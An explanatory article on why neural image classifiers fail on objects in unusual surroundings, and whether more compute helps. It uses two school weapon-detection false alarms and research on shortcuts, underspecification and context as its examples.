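# Out-of-context failures of neural classifiers and whether more compute removes them

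## What a neural classifier is and what counts as out of context

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns an input one of a set of labels, usually with a score for each label. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of text, and the labels may be animal species, diagnoses or, in a security system, "gun" and "no gun". Engineers train the network on examples whose labels they already know, then measure how often it is right on similar examples. A network can be very accurate on this test and still misjudge a clearly visible object in an unusual setting, such as a train in an office. Larger networks that use more compute have usually been more accurate on average, but average accuracy doesn't show how much they improve on these out-of-context cases, which can matter most to people who rely on a classifier.

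### Two false alarms in schools

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a weapon-detection system that searches frames from the school district's cameras, flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed him, according to the BBC's *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*.

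People had looked at the image before that happened. A spokesperson for Omnilert's vendor, quoted in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, said that the picture sent to the company's personnel closely resembled a gun and that the alert went on to the district within seconds. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police department colleague had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had not noticed the cancellation, as The Baltimore Banner reported. The students' suit alleges instead that she overrode it. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI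 gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) dates the suit to 17 November 2026.

The vendor first replied that "the process functioned as intended", according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Its statement a year later, in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, included an apology and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In both replies, the vendor places the fault in what happened after the network produced its output. This is partly fair, since the district's reviewers caught the mistake in two minutes, but the network had made the mistake and the company's own staff had let it through.

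The second incident took place on 9 December 2025 at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown after a system sold by ZeroEyes flagged a figure in camouflage with a suspected weapon, which was in fact a clarinet. The police report, quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), describes the instrument as held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". In the fullest account, The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), ZeroEyes says that trained employees review alerts before they go out, so human review failed to stop this one. While an officer was already searching classrooms, police dispatchers looked at the image more closely and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room, dressed as a military character from a Christmas film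 for a costume day.

"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," the ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post, arguing that sending police was better than not sending them. That may be a reasonable defence of raising the alarm, given the harm that could follow from missing a gun, but the label was still wrong. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said in the same article that a reviewer told by a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds matter, will lean towards agreeing. His point applies to any system in which a person reviews a classifier's alarms.

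Alaimo attributed the clarinet alert to the student's pose, but that describes the picture and is not evidence of what the network responded to. For the snack bag, the two accounts conflict. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the bag was not the perceived threat and that the alert was based on the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle". The Baltimore Banner mentions no experiment behind either explanation. One could test them by running the network again on edited copies of the frame, with the same hand empty or the same bag lying on a bench. No published analysis of this kind shows what either network responded to. Edited frames would also be a good way to examine the inspector general's finding of no racial bias in the system, which is disputed by the grandfather of Allen, who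 is Black.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the final layer, which produces one score for each label. A score can be any number, positive or negative.

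A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for label $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose that a network knows three labels and gives a picture these scores:

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
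|---|---|---|---|
| gun | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.90 |
| phone | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| snack bag | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

The network outputs "gun, 90 per cent". According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the students' complaint alleges that the Kenwood alert carried such a rating. The softmax formula does not guarantee that nine in ten alerts like this one show a real gun. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6.0, −8.5 and −9.5 give the same 90 per cent, although the picture now scores poorly for every label. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a network shown a clarinet will still divide all its confidence among gun, phone and snack bag unless somebody adds a "none of these" label.

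Training sets the weights. For each example, the developers compute a loss, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture in the table shows a gun, the loss is 0.11. If it shows a snack bag, the loss is 3.61. An algorithm then calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the dataset many times. With softmax, the push on each score equals the difference between the label's probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the picture shows a snack bag, the gun score gets a downward push of 0.90, the phone score a downward push of 0.07, and the snack-bag score an upward push of 0.97.

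In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) write the standard training objective, the quantity that training reduces, as the mean loss over all training examples plus an optional penalty that does not depend on the data. Every example has the same weight in that mean, so a rare kind of example has little total weight. If 50 of 10,000 pictures show an object in strange surroundings, a network that gets only those 50 wrong is 99.5 per cent accurate. It may even have reached that accuracy by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as grass in pictures of cows.

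### Out of context, out of distribution, adversarial

Classifiers fail on several kinds of difficult input, and a remedy for one need not help with another.

An input is out of context when its surroundings are unusual for its label or typical of a label that does not apply. Madras and Zemel treat such inputs as having a low but nonzero probability under the training distribution, the notional source of the training examples. They call a picture a hard positive if it shows the object without its usual context, such as an airplane photographed from inside the cabin with no sky in view. In a hard negative, the usual context is present but the object is missing. For the label "bowl", an example is a dining table laid for a large dinner with no bowls on it. They trained networks in the ordinary way on 171 yes-or-no questions about whether a given thing appears in a photograph. For nearly all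 of the questions, the average loss was higher on the hard cases than on positives or negatives in general, so the category does identify pictures that are harder for networks to classify.

The clarinet looks like a hard negative. Camouflage and a shouldered posture would lead one to expect a rifle, and The Washington Post reports that developers usually train these detectors on material such as images of people holding guns. But this is a guess about ZeroEyes's network, and confirming it would require knowing what the company trained it on and whether the costume and posture affected the score more than the instrument's shape did.

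An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a chest X-ray given to a network trained on holiday photographs. The training data has no examples of this kind, not even rare ones, to give more weight to, and the correct label may not be one the network can output. The sensible response is often to refuse to classify the input.

The line between out-of-context and out-of-distribution inputs is less firm than the definitions suggest. Madras and Zemel call the notion of context "ill-defined" and note that other authors draw the line elsewhere. Peters and colleagues study contexts that were absent from training, while Xiao and colleagues study backgrounds that are unusual for the class of object. Madras and Zemel's framework covers both. It includes a wildlife test with photographs from cameras that supplied no training images, and a satellite-image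 test with pictures from later years. Another author could fairly call either test out of distribution. The framework also lets a test designer remove the out-of-context pictures from the training set. A cow on a beach then goes from rare to absent in the training data, and the same photograph changes category. The term "out of context" therefore describes a relation between an input and a training set, so a buyer who does not know what a vendor trained on cannot say for certain which category a picture belongs to.

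An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, using a search, to make the classifier err. People usually barely notice the change. Someone with access to the network can calculate how a small change to each number in the image would move the score for a wrong label. Each effect is tiny, but an image contains so many numbers that the effects add up. If an image consists of 100,000 numbers and each affects the score with a strength of 0.01, shifting every number by 0.01 in the helpful direction moves the score by 10 points, at least in a network simple enough for the effects to sum. In the example above, "snack bag" trailed "gun" by only 3.5. Such inputs hardly ever arise by accident, because a random disturbance almost never lines up that well with the weights. Nobody ran a search in Oviedo, where the student told police that he was unaware of how he was holding his clarinet.

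### Two senses of "unpredictable"

People often call these failures unpredictable, and they mean two different things by it.

Users cannot predict when the error will happen. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes a claim by Omnilert's vendor that its system distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. Even if that is true on average, a principal cannot use it to predict that a hand near a pocket on a particular evening will set off an alarm. The company and the inspector general gave conflicting explanations of the error, which shows that it was hard to explain even afterwards.

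The other is that equally accurate models disagree on the same input. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Suppose that each network answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 950 of 1,000 test pictures. They never disagree if they make the same 50 mistakes, but they disagree on 100 pictures if they share none, and their accuracy is 95 per cent in both cases. If 10 of the 1,000 pictures are out of context, one network could get all 10 right and the other all 10 wrong while both still score 95 per cent overall. Madras and Zemel point to this problem when they describe deep learning as typically yielding "underspecified" models, meaning that the training data do not determine which of many equally good solutions training will reach.

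Either kind of unpredictability can occur without the other. Every network trained on a certain dataset might rely on grass to recognise cows and fail on the same beach photographs. The networks would then agree, and the failure would surprise only users who did not know about the grass. A developer can measure disagreement by training several networks and comparing them. To anticipate failures, users need tests on the right kinds of picture or some understanding of what the network relies on. The school incidents are evidence only of failures that users did not expect, not of disagreement between networks, because the reports of each incident concern a single system.

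### Where extra compute can go

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A developer who hopes to reduce failures can use it in three main ways.

The most familiar way to use more compute is to train a larger model on more data. Doubling the network's size and the number of examples it processes roughly quadruples the training compute. More data also includes more rare cases. If one picture in 200 is out of context, a set of 10,000 pictures has 50 of them and a set of 10 million has 50,000. But their share of the average loss stays the same, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the larger network learns them any better.

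Adversarial training uses extra compute to make a network more resistant to deliberate manipulation. At each step, the developers search for a small change to an image that makes the network err, then train it on the changed image with the correct label. With a ten-round search, each step takes about eleven times as much compute as in ordinary training. The resulting resistance may not help the network recognize a clarinet in an odd position.

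The remaining option is to use more computation per decision after training has finished. A system can run the network on several altered copies of an image and combine the answers. It can also pass the image to a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, and have that model write out its reasoning before it answers. Every input requires this extra computation. Baltimore County's system covers 9,500 cameras, by the inspector general's count. At an assumed one frame per second from each, that makes about 820 million decisions a day, and ten times the computation per frame means ten times the computing bill. A district could save most of that money by first running a network that needs little computation, then using the more intensive method only on the frames it flags. This can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a gun that the first network misses.

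## Why classifiers fail out of context, and what unlimited training could fix

Extra computation removes a failure only if it addresses the cause, and out-of-context failures have several causes. Training may reward a network for recognising the surroundings instead of the object. Many different networks may fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on chance. The input may be unlike anything in the training data. Sometimes the surroundings are better evidence than the object's appearance, so even the best possible classifier will misclassify some pictures.

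### Shortcuts

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a small demonstration with a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, its closest label to "cow" was "mammal".

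Three pictures are weak evidence, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists set up at fixed spots in the wild. Each camera's pictures all have nearly the same background. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network to recognise 15 classes of animal at ten of the locations and tested it at nine others. The network misclassified 19 per cent of new images from the familiar locations and 41 per cent of images from the new ones.

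A second network, which they trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, had an error rate of 8 per cent at the old locations and 20 per cent at new ones. Cropping more than halved the errors, but the error rate still more than doubled at a new location. The background probably doesn't explain all of these differences. Lighting and camera angle also change at a new location, and cropping enlarges distant animals as well as removing background. A change in the mix of species is a less likely explanation, because the overall mix was similar at the old and new locations.

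In supplementary experiments, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, then half, then all of the images from each location. Accuracy on cropped images from new locations rose from 80.6 to 83.0 to 83.4 per cent, so the second doubling gained only 0.4 points. More pictures from the same ten cameras mostly repeat the same ten backgrounds. Going from two training locations to ten hardly helped either, although the researchers expected the gap between familiar and new locations to narrow with far more than ten. They also estimated that a class needs 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new locations that 500 examples give at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted through widely scattered points. The network is now old, but *WildIng* (2026) still evaluates a wildlife model on the same images, as well as on photographs from the Serengeti.

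A shortcut can also be in the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) made a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed it to a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. The network gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, and "cat" was not among its top three labels. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to classify by shape, as people do. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, since the same architecture could learn to use shape.

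*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning, which psychologists and educators also see in animals and students. Some shortcuts are invisible to people. These shortcuts, called non-robust features, are faint patterns that predict the label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

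*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) tested how much an object's surroundings reduce a classifier's accuracy in everyday scenes. It used ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs for which crowd workers placed household objects in varied settings and at odd angles. Barbu and colleagues, who built ObjectNet, had reported that leading networks lost about 40 to 45 per cent in accuracy compared with ImageNet. Borji drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 of the pictures, covering the 113 categories that also occur in ImageNet, and gave six networks only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by around 20 to 30 per cent in his own runs, and by 10 to 15 per cent against the figures that Barbu and colleagues had published. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 per cent.

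This gain does not isolate the effect of misleading context, because cropping removes other objects as well as the background. ObjectNet scenes contain many objects, while ImageNet pictures often contain one, so a network might label the table under the banana and receive no credit. A considerable gap to ImageNet remains after cropping and must have other causes, such as unusual angles. Borji adds that people also find many of the pictures hard.

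A separate experiment shows why training would favour the surroundings. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, trained a network on scenes with the object removed and had it name what was missing. It was right for 73.5 per cent of objects in a dataset with 20 categories and for 63.4 per cent in COCO, which has 80. Some of this accuracy may come from frequent categories or the size of the missing region, but the surroundings are clearly informative. They add little when the object is visible. On COCO, a network that received only the object was right 86.7 per cent of the time, and the best result with surroundings included was 87.7 per cent. A network can therefore label many ordinary pictures from either the object or its surroundings, and a test on such pictures won't show which it uses.

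### Equal test accuracy, different networks

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) experimentally tests underspecification, in which training can end in any of many equally accurate networks. The paper distinguishes this from structural failure, in which a shortcut improves accuracy on data from the training source. Its example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the suspicious lesions, sometimes perhaps using information that was not in the photograph, so any network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Every well-trained network should therefore learn to rely on the ink, whereas under underspecification only some networks need to learn a given shortcut.

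The researchers illustrate the problem with a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate that depends on how fast people infect others minus how fast they recover. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with an illness lasting ten days fits this exactly (0.3 − 1/10), and so does a rate of 0.7 with an illness lasting two days (0.7 − 1/2). But in the standard model, infections peak at about 30 per cent of the population in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second. Fitting the early growth more closely can't show which is right, because both already fit it perfectly.

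D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples. They also ran the final stage of training 30 times for Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger model that Google had first trained on about 300 million images. They tested all the networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
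|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% (± 0.1) | 86.2% (± 0.1) |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (± 2.4) | 55.5% (± 0.8) |
| Accuracy on pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (± 0.8) | 46.2% (± 1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (± 0.2) | 52.0% (± 0.5) |
| Disagreement between two networks on ImageNet pictures of ObjectNet's classes | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement between two networks on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

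The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between networks. The ResNet-50 networks differed about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on corrupted pictures. The differences were smaller on ObjectNet, which is closer to the out-of-context problem. All the ResNet-50 networks got roughly a quarter of its pictures right, so the seed hardly affected the number of errors. It affected individual answers much more, since two networks gave different labels for half of the pictures. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable at such low accuracy, because two networks can be wrong in different ways. But a statistical comparison with randomly scattered errors indicated that some networks were systematically better at ObjectNet than others.

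The larger model did much better on every test, and its trained versions disagreed with one another less. Even so, their disagreement rate was 9 per cent on ordinary pictures and 25 per cent on ObjectNet. These figures probably understate the problem, because all 30 BiT networks shared the same first stage of training, which accounts for most of the computation. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may cause a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

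A network's reliance on a shortcut can depend on the seed. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. On sentences where a model could assume a worker's sex from the occupation, the correlation between the models' assumptions and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In another test, the performance of ten networks for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. A hospital with such a camera could receive a better or worse network by chance, and could not tell which from the vendor's test accuracy.

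### Far from the training data

Two well-known results about inputs unlike anything in the training data seem to contradict each other. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network can become arbitrarily confident on such inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often drift towards a constant, low-confidence prediction.

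The proof concerns networks built with ReLUs, functions that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches between these two behaviors, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so every label's score is a linear function of the input. The switches divide all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function for each label.

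Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and have no dents, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There, the difference between the scores of labels $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are the weights that apply in that region and $a_k$ and $a_j$ are constants. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the second does not. After softmax, a difference that grows without limit pushes the leading label towards 100 per cent. With two labels and a difference of $0.1\alpha$, the probability is 73 per cent at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.3 per cent at $\alpha = 50$. The proof works for almost every $x$, provided that no two labels have identical weights in the region.

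However, an image's pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot become brighter without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore tested it on random noise. For a network trained on handwritten digits, multiplying the noise by 1.5 was typically enough to reach 99.9 per cent confidence. For a network trained on house numbers, the factor was 28. When they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, each of their four ordinary networks was still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the images. The problem therefore also occurs with valid images, though strange ones.

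Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images or text, then measured the outputs on inputs that differed from the training data, such as sketches, blurred faces or reviews by new customers. The images differed in what they showed, but their pixel values stayed in a normal range. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the output usually came to what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the best output for a network that has to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, it equals each label's share of the training data. If a tenth of the training pictures show guns, the constant is 10 per cent for "gun".

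They traced the drift to the size of the signal inside the network. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to the limited set of patterns found in training images. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. This leaves the biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds whatever the input is. In the networks they examined, the combined effect of the biases came close to the optimal constant.

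Both results can hold in the same network. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "gun" and "no gun", and its biases alone put "gun" 2.2 points behind, which gives it a probability of 10 per cent. A typical picture of a gun adds a signal of 6 points, so "gun" leads by 3.8 and its probability is 98 per cent. In a picture unlike any in training, the signal might shrink to 0.6. "Gun" is then 1.6 points behind and its probability is 17 per cent, not far from the 10 per cent that the biases give alone. If that same picture's numbers are multiplied by 20 and the signal grows in proportion, the signal reaches 12, the lead becomes 9.8, and the probability exceeds 99.99 per cent. The bias is the same in all three cases, so the probability changes only because the signal's size relative to the bias changes.

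Hein and colleagues measured the same drift. Their ordinary digit classifier had an average confidence of 99 per cent on digits, 65 per cent on pictures of clothing and 49 per cent on greyscale photographs. But confidence is not a reliable warning of unfamiliar images. Another of their networks, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, was still 80 per cent confident on average on pictures of house numbers.

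Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial inputs produced a larger signal than ordinary ones, as did portraits with speckled noise in a network that estimates people's ages. The network's age estimates rose as the researchers added more noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise strongly activated a shortcut feature even though the input was unfamiliar.

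With out-of-context pictures, the signal may often fail to shrink, because each part matches patterns that the network has learned, even though the combination is rare. A cow on a beach is a familiar animal in a familiar place, and a figure in camouflage is probably nothing new to a gun detector. The combination may also cause trouble of its own, since layers can store more features than they have dimensions, known as superposition, and those features may then interfere with one another. In any case, how cautious the constant is depends on the training data. If half of a vendor's training pictures show guns, an output that drifts to the constant ends up at 50 per cent.

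### Context as evidence

None of this means that a classifier should ignore the surroundings. Trains are rare in offices, and a blurred long shape in an office is more likely to be a filing cabinet. Bayes' rule gives the correct weight to each piece of evidence:

$$\text{odds after seeing the object} = \text{odds from the scene} \times \text{strength of the evidence in the pixels}$$

The strength of the evidence is the probability of these pixels if the object is a train, divided by their probability if it is something else in the same kind of scene. Suppose the scene alone gives odds of 1:500 for a train, and the pixels favour one by 100:1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1:5, a probability of about 17 per cent. If the pixels favour a train by 5,000:1, the odds become 10:1 and the probability about 91 per cent.

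A softmax classifier can do this calculation by adding scores, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. The office lowers the score for "train" by 6.2 points relative to "no train". The weaker pixel evidence raises it by only 4.6 points, so "no train" still scores higher, but the stronger evidence raises it by 8.5, which is enough for "train" to score higher.

With the weaker evidence, the best single answer is "no train", which will be wrong for one such picture in six, compared with five in six for "train". Some out-of-context errors therefore occur even when the classifier gives the best answer the weak evidence allows, and no training can remove them. A sharper camera or a second frame could remove them by strengthening the evidence. Surroundings should also matter more when an object is small, as Borji found in his study of detectors.

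A correct probability of 17 per cent can still justify an alarm if failing to detect a train is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. The ZeroEyes co-founder defended the clarinet alert with essentially the same argument about guns. That argument supports a low threshold for calling the police, but a classifier that outputs 90 per cent when the evidence supports 17 is still wrong.

The argument also doesn't justify failures on clearly visible objects. If anyone can see a train in the picture, the pixels favour a train by far more than 5,000:1, perhaps by millions to one, so a 1:500 handicap should hardly matter. A classifier that still outputs "no train" has extracted too little information from the pixels or given the scene too much weight. The cow on the beach looks like a failure of this kind.

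The odds learned for a type of scene may also be wrong for the place where the classifier is used. In the office of a model-railway shop, the odds of a train might be 1:5 instead of 1:500. The weaker pixel evidence of 100:1 then gives 20:1, or 95 per cent. A network that has learned the odds for ordinary offices will output 17 per cent for the same pixels, because nothing in its training distinguished this kind of office from the others.

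### What unlimited training would fix

Imagine a developer with unlimited computation, a network large enough to represent any function, a training algorithm that always finds the lowest loss, and an endless supply of fresh pictures from one fixed source. Take one particular input, and let $q$ be the true probability, among all pictures identical to it, that the label is "train". If the network outputs $p$, its average loss on this input is

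$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this function is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only when $p = q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true probability. For the blurred train, where $q$ is one in six, an output of 17 per cent has an average loss of 0.45, while a network that puts too much weight on the office and outputs 1 per cent has an average loss of 0.78.

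The total loss is the average of such terms over all inputs, each weighted by how often the input occurs. An unlimited learner can minimise every term separately, so it outputs the true probability for every input that occurs in training, however rare. An input that never occurs has zero weight, so the learner's output for it doesn't affect the total loss.

In the ideal case, the grass shortcut disappears if the source includes cows on beaches, even very occasionally, because the network has to label them correctly to reach the lowest loss. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to underspecification, which arises when the training data lacks the combinations that would distinguish the right features from the spurious ones. With enough of those combinations, the networks have to give the same predictions on them. The weak-evidence errors remain, because 17 per cent is the right answer. The errors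 from surgical ink also remain. The ink does indicate cancer in the training source, so more training would, if anything, make the network rely on it more precisely, and the ideal network uses it fully and then fails in a clinic where nobody has marked the lesions.

Unlimited computation helps much less when the set of pictures is fixed. If no picture appears twice with different labels, a network reaches the lowest possible loss by assigning every training picture its recorded label with certainty. A large network can do this by memorising the pictures, which does not determine its output for any other picture. Many different networks therefore reach the lowest loss, and Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that they can generalise differently. Training for longer on the same data does not guarantee one that generalises correctly.

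Real training lies between these cases, and there the number of examples matters. If an object appears in a particular setting once in 100,000 images, ImageNet's 1.28 million images would contain about 13 examples, and a collection of two billion would contain 20,000. If a network relies on a shortcut and gives the right label a probability of only 1 per cent on these images, its loss on each is 4.6. Together, these images add 0.000046 to the average loss at either scale.

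Yet the larger collection can still change which network training prefers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result for Bayesian learning, in which one compares whole solutions by how probable the data makes them. After $n$ examples, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the smaller value of

$$n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose that the solution with the shortcut is simpler by 10 units of $\lambda$, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the fuller solution makes no errors on the rare setting. With ImageNet, the shortcut costs about 59 units of loss over the 13 examples but saves about 141 in complexity, so it wins. With two billion images it costs 92,000 and saves 214, and it loses by a wide margin. The balance tips at a little over three million images. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian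 learning and need not follow this formula, as the researchers note, but it shows how a shortcut can survive in one dataset and disappear in a larger one although the rare pictures have the same share of both.

The count of 20,000 also assumes that the examples differ. If they all come from one webcam, they may teach the network little more than one picture would, as the camera-trap experiment suggests. Rare conditions can also occur together. An object in a one-in-100,000 setting, seen from a one-in-100,000 angle, occurs once in ten billion pictures if the two are independent, so a collection of two billion has only an 18 per cent chance of containing a single example. Such rare cases still matter, because there are a great many possible combinations and a camera network that processes 820 million frames a day, as in the Baltimore County estimate, would process ten billion in under two weeks.

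## How to measure out-of-context failure

Two testers can report different failure rates for the same classifier, because the rate depends on which pictures they count as out of context, how they score the answers and what they compare the score with. To get a figure that others can check, a tester has to define context, build a test set that fits the definition, choose a metric, set a baseline and compute the uncertainty, in that order.

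### Choosing a notion of context

Madras and Zemel break this choice into three steps. The tester picks extra information about each picture, such as its date, its background or the camera that took it. A yes-or-no rule based on this information then marks pictures as out of context. Finally, the tester keeps only marked pictures in the test set and, for a stricter test, only unmarked ones in the training set. For Waterbirds, a well-known test in which researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds, the rule marks a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

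Madras and Zemel wrote two such rules for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects and, in a later extension, materials such as grass and sky. Their co-occurrence criterion looks for things that usually accompany an object and take up more of the picture than it does. For an object $Y$ and a possible cue $C$, they average the difference in area over all training pictures that contain the object:

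$$A(C,Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y)\mid Y\text{ is present}\right]$$

Suppose three pictures show cows filling 20, 10 and 15 per cent of the frame and grass filling 60, 50 and 0 per cent, where an absent cue has an area of zero. Subtracting the cow's area from the grass's gives 40, 40 and −15 points, an average of about 22. Grass counts as a cue for cows because this average exceeds the threshold of 5 points. A picture with a cow is a hard positive if every cue for cows fills less than 10 per cent of it. A picture without a cow is a hard negative if at least one of those cues fills more than 10 per cent.

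Their gist criterion uses the five captions that come with each COCO picture. A language model converts each caption into a list of numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers average the five lists and compare the result with the average for all training pictures that contain a cow. In the test set, a picture with a cow is a hard positive if the similarity is below 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match), and a picture without a cow is a hard negative if it is above 0.24. The researchers set the thresholds separately for each label, so that the gist criterion gives as many hard pictures as the co-occurrence criterion.

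The two criteria can select different pictures. Cows standing on pavement are a hard positive by co-occurrence, since there is no grass, but not by gist, since the cows are the subject of the picture. A photograph of a giraffe with several white cows on a grassy field behind it is a hard positive by gist but not by co-occurrence. For bowls, the co-occurrence criterion selected the bowl-less dinner table described earlier, while the gist criterion selected a paper plate on a desk. The giraffe picture also shows a weakness of the gist criterion. Caption writers tend to leave out small background objects, so the criterion may select cows that are hard to see as well as cows that are out of place.

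For their final tests, Madras and Zemel kept 12 of the 171 labels, choosing those with the largest gap in loss between hard pictures and all pictures, so the results apply to labels where context is a known problem. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random picture with the object than to a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ordinary networks averaged 0.865 on the co-occurrence pictures and 0.826 on the gist pictures. The gist pictures were harder for ten of the 12 labels, including "bowl" (0.642, against 0.749 on the co-occurrence pictures), but easier for "tie" (0.822 against 0.742).

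The choice even affects how well a remedy seems to work. One training method concentrates on whichever group of pictures currently has the highest loss. It raised the AUC on hard pictures by 0.24 for Waterbirds, 0.05 for the co-occurrence pictures and only 0.02 for the gist pictures. A vendor could truthfully quote the Waterbirds figure and still mislead a buyer whose problem is more like the gist pictures.

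Context can mean other things too. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) includes an object's size and position relative to its neighbours. *OODBench* (2026) covers objects with little connection to the main scene and familiar objects in unusual forms. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) also tests unusual colours, on which most models score around 30 per cent. It reports that current models still misclassify objects that break the usual patterns of co-occurrence. For a school's gun detector, a sensible definition of context would cover costumes, musical instruments and sports equipment, regardless of what the published tests use.

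### Building the test set

Searching an annotated collection yields natural photographs, but sometimes very few. Madras and Zemel's test set of 24,657 photographs contains only 55 hard positives for "kite".

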